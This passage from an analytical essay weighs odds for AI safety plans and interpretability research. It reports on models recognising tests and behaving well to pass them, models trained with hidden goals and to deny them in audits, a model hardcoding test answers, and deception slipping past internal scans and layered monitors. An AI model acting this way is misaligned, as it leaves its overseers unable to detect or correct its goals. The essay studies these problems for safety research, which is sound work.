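The phrase "very unlikely" also hid much disagreement. One commenter thought researchers might solve technical alignment within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to it, many of them from similar starting assumptions. On that view, the lack of success so far is weak evidence against future success. Another commenter, who shared MIRI's pessimism, said that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". That person's case for a halt depends heavily on the probability of technical success. With a figure, others could have asked how high that probability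 would have to be before policy stopped being the priority. By December 2024, MIRI had moved from comparing odds to a necessity argument, writing that without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely.

### Errors from multiplying steps

A plan can be likely to fail even when each condition it depends on is likely to hold. The forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the plan has a 43% chance of working. The post recommends adding alternative routes. Google's plan already has them at one point, where it can work if developers can align an early AI system that helps with later ones or if misalignment is easy to spot. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of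 working, there is a 75% chance that at least one does.

The 43% could be far off if the conditions are not independent. If all eight depended only on one underlying fact, such as how hard alignment is, they would hold or fail together, and the plan would have a 90% chance of success. If no two conditions ever failed together, the chance would be only 20%.

When any one route is enough, the same kind of dependence lowers the chance of success. Suppose the world is equally likely to be forgiving, with each of the four survival stories 90% likely to succeed, or unforgiving, with each only 10% likely. Each story then has a 50% chance overall, and treating them as independent gives a P(doom) of 6.25%. The correct figure is 33%, because in an unforgiving world all four tend to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues' formula avoids this error if the person filling it in actually imagines that the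 earlier stories have failed before estimating the later ones, which is hard to do.

The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster splits up. Someone with no strong opinions might assign 50% to each of four routes or conditions. If survival has four sufficient routes, this gives a 6% chance of doom, but if survival has four necessary conditions, it gives a 6% chance of survival.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) knew about these dangers when they estimated, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms, 40% that AI would learn faster than people do, 16% that it would be cheap enough to run, 60% that good robots would be available and 46% that industry would build enough chips and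 power plants. Five more steps covered delays from regulation, AI itself, wars, pandemics and depressions. Each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and the product of all ten was still only 0.4%.

They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities was "almost fated to produce low odds", and that the result could be unfair if a forecaster overlooked parallel paths or did not raise the later estimates enough after assuming the earlier steps succeeded. They denied making either error, saying that their steps did not assume any particular algorithm and that their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed the earlier steps succeeded.

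Their answer to the second charge is the weaker one. In the discussion under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, they said they had assumed forerunners of AGI, such as human-level AI that was too expensive for most uses, but did not expect these to cause an "insane productivity explosion" in building factories and power plants. But if there is a 10% chance of a world in which capable AI speeds up almost everything, making each of the ten steps 90% likely, that world alone would contribute 3.5 percentage points to the overall probability, nearly nine times their total. Each early success would also be evidence that we live in such a world, so the estimates for later steps should rise steeply.

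Progress since 2023 cannot settle a forecast about 2043, especially one with such a high bar. Human-level AI that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not meet that bar if it was too expensive to run widely. But AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes the 60% estimate for the algorithms look far too low. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it still believed AGI might be built soon, as it had in April 2025, but was highly uncertain about the year.

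Treating the algorithms and fast learning as certain raises Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% to 1.7%. Treating low running costs as certain too raises it to about 10%, the combined probability of the other seven steps. But those seven probabilities would change if AI became that capable and cheap. It could help design robots and plan factories, and it could also provoke the regulation and wars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared. Anyone updating the forecast would have to estimate all seven again.

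## The view that numbers on safety plans mislead

Some researchers would rather not put numbers on safety plans. One objection is that research changes too quickly for anyone to write a plan worth assigning odds to. Another is that the odds rest on so little evidence that stating them makes guesses look like knowledge.

### Forecast, fix and repeat

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, raised the first objection on an online forum in 2026, speaking for himself and not for DeepMind. When a commenter asked whether he had a plan for the risk of misaligned superintelligence, Shah replied that he did not think it made sense to "have a plan" as the AI safety community uses the phrase. He said that if he had one, it might be to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat.

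In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah gave an example of how quickly good advice can go out of date. Two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of training models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Researchers now tend to prefer removing such material, because it might teach a model to act like a malicious AI, and a misaligned model would learn from it which safeguards to evade. Shah thinks a company that had committed to the earlier advice would now be making its models less safe.

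People who judge a team by the odds of its written plan can also badly underestimate its chance of success, because the team can replace methods that fail. Suppose a plan has to work for five successive generations of AI, and its methods have a 60% chance of working for each. If the team follows the plan exactly, its chance of getting through all five is 8%. If the team catches 80% of the failures in time and replaces the method, its chance is 66%.

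But the 66% depends on how many failures the team catches. If it catches only 40% of them, the chance falls to 25%. Shah expects to see many problems early, because he thinks AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort. He grants that safety methods that work on systems that cannot take over must at some point also work on systems that can, and that a misaligned system might behave well until it can take over. But he thinks this step is much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, a Google model, to superintelligence.

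Even without a plan, Shah could estimate the probability that a problem will show up in time to be fixed. He already makes some estimates of this kind. Many people worry that within a year or two developers will lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but his median estimate is four to five years.

### Did Apollo have a plan?

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that worlds that survive have a written plan for doing so, and had one decades before they reached the point our world was at in 2022. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). His disagreement number 26 is that surviving worlds probably do not have "a plan in the sense Eliezer is looking for". He added that Yudkowsky did not seem to have an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in the real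 world. Shah cited this point in the forum exchange.

It is weak support, because Christiano gave no examples and said that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. His first disagreement supports Shah's view more strongly. Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but denied that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He also conceded that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, humanity would be much better off starting with a plan that looks workable on paper. The value of such a plan therefore depends on how likely the problem is to be severe and emerge quickly.

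The commenter who had questioned Shah expected any large, important project to have a roadmap. Shah said this matched his experience of projects of up to about ten person-years, but not of large ones. The commenter, who had not checked, then offered odds of at least 10 to 1 that projects such as Apollo and Manhattan had a high-level roadmap quite early on. The commenter defined this as a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if the engineers later discarded all of them. Shah answered that DeepMind did have a plan by this standard, published in 2025, but that people in AI safety usually mean something quite different by "plan".

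He was referring to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the Google plan for which a forum post listed eight conditions that must all hold. It describes itself as "a roadmap rather than a solution" and has two lines of defence against misalignment. DeepMind would try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge what the model does. It would also monitor the model and restrict its access to other systems, to limit the damage if training failed.

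The paper therefore only partly meets the critic's standard. It covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later research. Shah and colleagues expect that aligned AI systems will be helping to align their successors by then. The critic had asked about superintelligence, and Shah answered that the paper's methods could scale that far, though he expected surprises.

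Shah and colleagues give no odds that their own approach will succeed, though they report many forecasts of AI progress by others, including a survey estimate of even odds that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2047. They also cite the Manhattan Project as a case where trial and error was not enough. Scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. A roadmap for building the bomb would not have shown whether it was safe to test one.

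### When to stop repeating

Someone who works in this way can still say what would make them stop. DeepMind already does this for some everyday harms. Shah told Wiblin that before each launch, DeepMind checks whether the model will do things like incite violence or help write suicide notes, and that it does not launch the model if the results are bad enough.

DeepMind could make a similar rule for catastrophic risks. According to Shah and colleagues, their approach can handle sudden improvements in AI capabilities as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model should not go in one step from being completely incapable of a task to doing it reliably. DeepMind could say how many such jumps in a year would make it stop training more powerful models. A team that looks a year ahead could also agree to stop if it found a serious problem that would take two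 years to fix.

The paper does say that DeepMind would rethink its plans if a new way of building AI replaced the current one, because many of them would no longer be appropriate. This is weaker than a stop condition, since a company can rethink its safety work while it continues to train larger models.

Shah doubts that companies can bind themselves in this way. In the full interview, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that Anthropic's first safety policy repeatedly used the word "commit" and that later versions weakened the wording. He would prefer outside auditors with good access to the company. But auditors could judge a company more easily if it had said in advance what should make it stop.

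His argument against commitments also applies only weakly to probability estimates, because people can revise them. Someone who gave a 60% chance that training on alignment research would help could have lowered it to 20% when the arguments changed, much as Wentworth became less confident in his plan.

### Probabilities without evidence

The other objection applies even if the plan never changes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) looked for a way to justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. Forecasters can sometimes count similar cases, as car insurers do with accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before. They can sometimes calculate from a theory instead, as they do for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large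 ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but their median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ended at 3% and 0.38%, respectively.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to trust about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

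This goes too far, because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Only one question in a hundred is then relevant, and luck outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. But skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to extinction from AI, so the point about the lack of similar cases still holds.

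They make this argument only about public policy, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, presumably including research funders. They also approve of forecasting AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests.

Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to estimates of P(S | X) than to estimates of P(X). If X is that interpretability tools will catch nine in ten deliberately planted faults by 2028, people can check whether it happens. But a precise milestone may not mean much. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, where more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate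 exams.

They recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies also need to be good if the risk is high.

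Suppose a restriction would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and a government would accept its costs to remove a 0.1% risk. The restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%. One of the tournament's two medians is above 1% and the other is below it, so the government cannot use them to decide, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a government that rejects the restriction because of its costs is still acting as if the risk were below 1%.

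Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities to rare or unique events can be useful for policy, partly because it lets people see who consistently predicts AI progress well. Forecasters can build such a record on the milestones that safety researchers hope to reach along the way, but not on extinction itself.

### Separating ignorance from chance

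A single probability can hide how little someone knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence supports rolling a star only to the degree 1/6, not the 1/3 you might estimate from the sides you have seen. Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief. The three hidden sides could all have stars too, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6.

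To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 and an expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 both give a catastrophe a probability of 25%. Belief and Plausibility are both 25% for the first expert, but they are 0.1% and 99.7% for the second, because the second has almost no evidence either way.

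The same questions apply to an agenda. A funder might give two agendas the same 25% chance of achieving X, one because a quarter of many similar projects succeeded, and the other because nobody has any idea. The funder might start with a small grant for the second agenda, because a cheap experiment could change that estimate a lot.

Lohn also shows how to combine the opinions of two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20% certain. Suppose each assigns the rest to no catastrophe, leaving nothing for ignorance. Multiplying their opinions gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 where they agree on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 where they agree on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are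 both 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%.

The answer changes a great deal if the experts meant something else by the remaining 85% and 80%:

| What the rest of each expert's opinion means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |
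| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 8% | 59% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean. But both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, and people who study AI risk often read the same papers. For experts like these, Lohn suggests a different method, similar to averaging. Someone also has to turn the result into a decision, and the probability they use depends on how they treat ignorance. Lohn's formula gives the nearly ignorant expert a probability of 25%, while splitting that expert's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gives 50%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that Belief and Plausibility may be no more accurate than probabilities. The method is mainly meant to describe risk more clearly.

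An ordinary range can often serve the same purpose. The chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, whatever is on the hidden sides of the die. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a star comes up. At $1 it is worth buying even if there is only one star, and at $7 it is not, even if there are four. At $3 it depends on the hidden sides, so it would help to look at one before deciding. A funder can likewise check whether the decision about an agenda would change anywhere in the range.

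### Odds that nobody states

People who refuse to give odds still have to choose what to work on. Shah and colleagues discuss a kind of interpretability that would reconstruct a model's algorithms directly from the numbers it learned in training. They think it could give very high confidence if it succeeded, but they do not focus on it because they think it is unlikely to scale up.

A funder's choice can imply something about the odds even if the funder never writes them down. By the formula for gain, a funder who prefers raising the chance of achieving X by 5 percentage points to raising the chance of achieving Y by 20 must think X would help at least four times as much, or have another reason, such as a good team to work on X.

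This comparison uses the difference each agenda makes, which an estimate of total risk does not provide. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect them.

Comparing agendas can also be easier than estimating the total risk. If one agenda would remove a tenth of the risk of AI takeover and another a twentieth, the first is twice as valuable whether the total risk is 10% or 0.1%. The total matters much more when the money could go to something other than AI safety, or when the agenda would place large burdens on other people, as an international slowdown would.

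## Interpretability: is it needed, and how likely is it to work?

The necessity argument for interpretability is mainly about deception. Developers can look for deceit by interacting with a model, Amodei wrote in a footnote to his 2025 essay, but a deceitful model's outward behaviour is exactly what they can't trust. He compared this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

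1. An advanced AI system might have goals that its developers did not intend, and might hide them.
2. A system that can recognise a test can behave well in it, whatever its goals are.
3. Good behaviour in tests therefore does not show that a system is safe.
4. Developers can tell whether the system is safe only by reading its internal computations, where a goal is much harder to hide.
5. The AI transition will go well only if developers can tell which systems are safe.

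If all the steps in this argument are right, success requires interpretability. The evidence that models can recognise tests is fairly good. Critics mostly dispute the word "only" in the last two steps.

### When models recognise a test

In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published that December, explains that this was not good news because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, it misbehaved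 about 8% of the time. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, so the 8% is not a reliable measure of how the model would behave outside tests.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a model. Anthropic trains one copy to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the description scores. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool found signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, but the low rate in real conversations suggests that the tool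 doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately.

In both cases behaviour alone would have misled the developers, and a tool that worked on the model's internals exposed the problem. This is good evidence that such tools are useful, but weaker evidence that they are necessary, because better tests might also have exposed the problem. However, DeepMind's team expects that it will be very hard, at least in the long run, to build tests realistic enough to fool future models.

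### Could anything else work?

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against this view in May 2025. He first presented his argument as a reply to Amodei, then corrected himself because Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim. Nanda agreed that behaviour is poor evidence, but thought that advocates were holding interpretability to a lower standard. He did not expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, and suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

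One of his reasons is that the tools miss a lot. Models store many concepts in overlapping groups of neurons, and researchers can only partly separate them. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers also have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models seem to contain some clean structure, but also a huge number of half-learned rules and special cases. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools give misleading results.

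Proving that deception is absent is harder still. Researchers who find a plan to deceive have learned something important, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and they have a scan that catches 90% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance that the model is deceptive is still 2.4%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch 99.6% of deceptive models.

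A reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Nanda answered that a superintelligence might hide something in the part people think they understand, but that he mainly doubted researchers could get anywhere near 99.9%.

He still wants companies to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. A detector that takes little compute could monitor everything a model does. Whenever it raised an alarm, it could trigger a check that takes more compute, such as a second AI that reads the model's written reasoning. A weak layer can help if it catches things that the others miss. If the other safeguards miss 30% of deceptive models and an interpretability tool catches 15% independently of them, the combination misses 25.5%. The tool adds nothing if it catches only models that the other safeguards already catch.

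Nanda's argument weakens the hope that interpretability will be enough more than it weakens the claim that interpretability is necessary. If no method is reliable, then either success is impossible or it does not require reliable methods. The remaining options he listed were not building superintelligence, relying on earlier AI systems to find better methods, and deploying superintelligence without reliable safeguards and accepting the risk.

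Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". He points out that people already align corporations and large software systems without fully understanding them, by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He also suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy. If so, a description simple enough for people to understand would fail too often, and one that was right 99.999% of the time would be too complicated to understand. For safety he would choose the reliable description. He still thinks interpretability could help as a diagnostic tool, for example to check which of two training methods leads to more deception, and he allows that it may turn out to be necessary.

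One weakness of the comparison with corporations is that a specification helps only if someone can check that the system follows it, which is difficult when the system recognises that it is being inspected. Barak acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems follow a specification robustly. But he thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, so he could accept that interpretability is necessary for alignment and still deny that it is necessary for success.

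### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can measure how well tools find hidden goals by planting goals in models and asking investigators to find them. Amodei described an early exercise like this at Anthropic, in which one team gave a model a flaw and four other teams tried to identify it. Three of the four succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. With four teams and one model, the exercise could not show how much the tools contributed.

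In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

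The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools did not read the models' internals. In the best one, a second AI wrote many opening passages for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, and similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The effect of tools that read or altered the models' internals depended heavily on how the models were trained to adopt their behaviour and to hide it. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training against confessing.

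A tool can lower the success rate by sending the investigator after false leads. When the investigator used a tool meant to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the investigator had the right clue but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A tool picked out features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools.

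Anthropic tested its new tool on a harder task, with more encouraging results. The company had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Earlier investigators had found the motivation by tracing the habits back to the training data, which may not be possible with a flaw that nobody planted. Without the training data, an investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With the new tool, the success rate rose to between 12% and 15%, at least a fourfold improvement, though most attempts still failed.

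### Do the results carry over to real models?

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on natural behaviours. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor saw the conversation, and in some runs could also use one of three tools that read activations.

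None of the three tools improved predictions, although all had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. An AI judge found an explicit statement of the link in one tool's output for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

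This is a reason not to assume that success on planted behaviours will carry over, but it is weak evidence about deception, because the predictor could already read the whole conversation and most of the behaviours were visible there. A tool that reads a model's internals should help most when the text omits the relevant information, as when Claude suspected a test and did not say so.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also distort the results in either direction. *Pando* (2026) tests whether tools can recover simple decision rules trained into models. It treats this as a favourable setting, so tools that struggle there are unlikely to succeed in real audits. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training had damaged the models, which chatted less well and reasoned unnaturally. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. The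 logit lens, a simple tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the test models may therefore have caused some of the tools' failures.

Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on documents about a planted behaviour carried obvious traces of it in their activations, which could instead make tools look better than they are. Nobody knows which kind of test model most resembles a future system that has developed a hidden goal by itself.

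### DeepMind's change of direction

Much of the field's effort has gone into sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept the model uses. They have usually judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reproduces the original activations.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that this measure can mislead. They tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

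They then compared ordinary sparse autoencoders, trained on real models, with partly random versions in which they had fixed important parts at random values or kept them close to random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones; 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts; and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits. Good scores on these tests therefore do not show that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts the model actually uses.

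Simpler tools often do at least as well as sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes a test of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. A method based on differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers of the model, so the features may not account for the whole gap. The review also compares sparse autoencoders with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one known thing in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders did better in some studies, but the advantage shrank when researchers built better probes. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really boring but effective.

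To use a probe, researchers have to know what they are looking for and have examples of it, but nobody has examples of a superintelligence planning a takeover. Sparse autoencoders can find things that nobody thought to look for, and Google DeepMind still rates them highly for this.

DeepMind's team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. The team made them more accurate, but could not tell what a given level of error meant for safety. It learned more from tasks with a clear result. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

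In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It now picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and finds a related task that it can check on today's models, trying the simplest methods first. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would do so within two to five. It recognises that a task can be a bad stand-in for the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that think "I should lie now" would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception.

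The team described full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and did not call for an end to it. Nanda's own estimate had shifted in a similar way, from a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a moderate one. In an interview with Wiblin, he said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defends the older aim in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He thinks developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI will probably be very different from today's. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes software by changing settings until it runs and so can't tell when it will break again.

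Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each made up of 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it does this in models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. On the strictest tests of understanding Gao can think of, every existing method scores zero. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, as a step towards doing the same for GPT-2. He grants that full understanding "might not even be possible".

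One commenter argued that no person can fully understand an AI system, because it contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. The commenter thought that studying one question at a time would run into the same problem, since hidden structure elsewhere in the system could make any answer wrong. The commenter still wanted people to do most of this research, because it might produce new tools and apply to very different AI systems.

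People can agree that Gao's project will probably fail and still disagree about whether to fund it, if they differ on how much full understanding would raise the chance of success. DeepMind's approach has the advantage that researchers will find out sooner if it isn't working.

### Where Anthropic's target stands

Amodei's target is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He did not define "reliably" or "most", so it is unclear exactly what would meet the target, but judging by the published audits, no tool is close.

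Anthropic has since set itself a more modest goal. In the May 2026 version of its public safety roadmap, it aimed by 1 October to include interpretability findings in its alignment assessments and to check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability evidence appeared in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It had done less testing with misaligned models than intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective, and the public roadmap now has no dated goal for interpretability.

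The same roadmap calls it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Amodei's bet on interpretability has a timeline of five to ten years, which ends between 2030 and 2035, at least three years later. He had hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to improve interpretability. Even a full two-year delay starting in early 2027 would end in 2029, before 2030. Automated researchers could also speed up interpretability, and Nanda has said that he cannot predict what large numbers of them would achieve. But developers would then rely on AI systems whose goals they could not yet check.

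### What this means for the odds

Interpretability's chance of success depends mostly on how much we want it to do. It has already contributed useful evidence to safety tests. The audits suggest that tools are unlikely to reliably detect most hidden goals by the end of 2027, but we can't derive a probability from them, because their success rates measure today's tools, and the best of these have improved quickly. Even Gao, who wants to try for full understanding, is unsure whether we can build tools that could prove a superintelligence isn't deceptive.

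None of the experiments measures the chance of success given X. An audit ends when the investigator names the hidden behaviour, but a company that found a deceptive model would still have to fix it or stop using it. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people that the model was deceptive. Fixing the model is also risky. Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as doctors do with patients. If the treatment only moves the deception to where the scan cannot detect it, the second scan will find nothing even though the model is still deceptive.

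The audits are weak evidence against setting the chance of success without interpretability to zero. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found more hidden behaviours with methods that didn't use the models' internals than with methods that did. But they had trained the models to keep a secret under questioning, which is much easier than outwitting investigators over months of use. The necessity argument is about systems that can outwit investigators for that long, and nobody has audited one. Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 is closer to that case, and the behavioural tests failed. A simple edit to the model's activations revealed the problem, although the researchers understood very little of the model's internals.

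## Scalable oversight: measured chances that weaker overseers succeed

The necessity argument for scalable oversight is that training relies on people to rate a model's work, and people won't be able to rate a superintelligence's work reliably. Such a system might write proofs, drug designs or safety plans that nobody could check. Raters would then reward whatever convinced them, and training would make the model more convincing whether or not it was right. Supporters conclude that developers need a way to extend human judgement to work that people can't judge unaided.

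Researchers have proposed several ways for weaker overseers to supervise stronger AI systems, which Google DeepMind's 2025 roadmap calls amplified oversight. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to attack. In another method, AI systems break a hard question into parts that people can check. In a third, they learn what people prefer on easy tasks and then help people rate harder ones.

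One alternative to scalable oversight is to train a model only on tasks that people can judge, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of generalisation and scalable oversight as the two leading candidates for training AI to do research that people judge badly. But developers who rely on generalisation still have to check whether it worked, which requires either a detailed theory of how models generalise or a way to judge the hard tasks. Developers may therefore find it easier to do without scalable oversight when training a model than when checking it.

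### OpenAI's four-year programme

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning a superintelligence within four years. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In a footnote, it added that a solution had to come with evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community.

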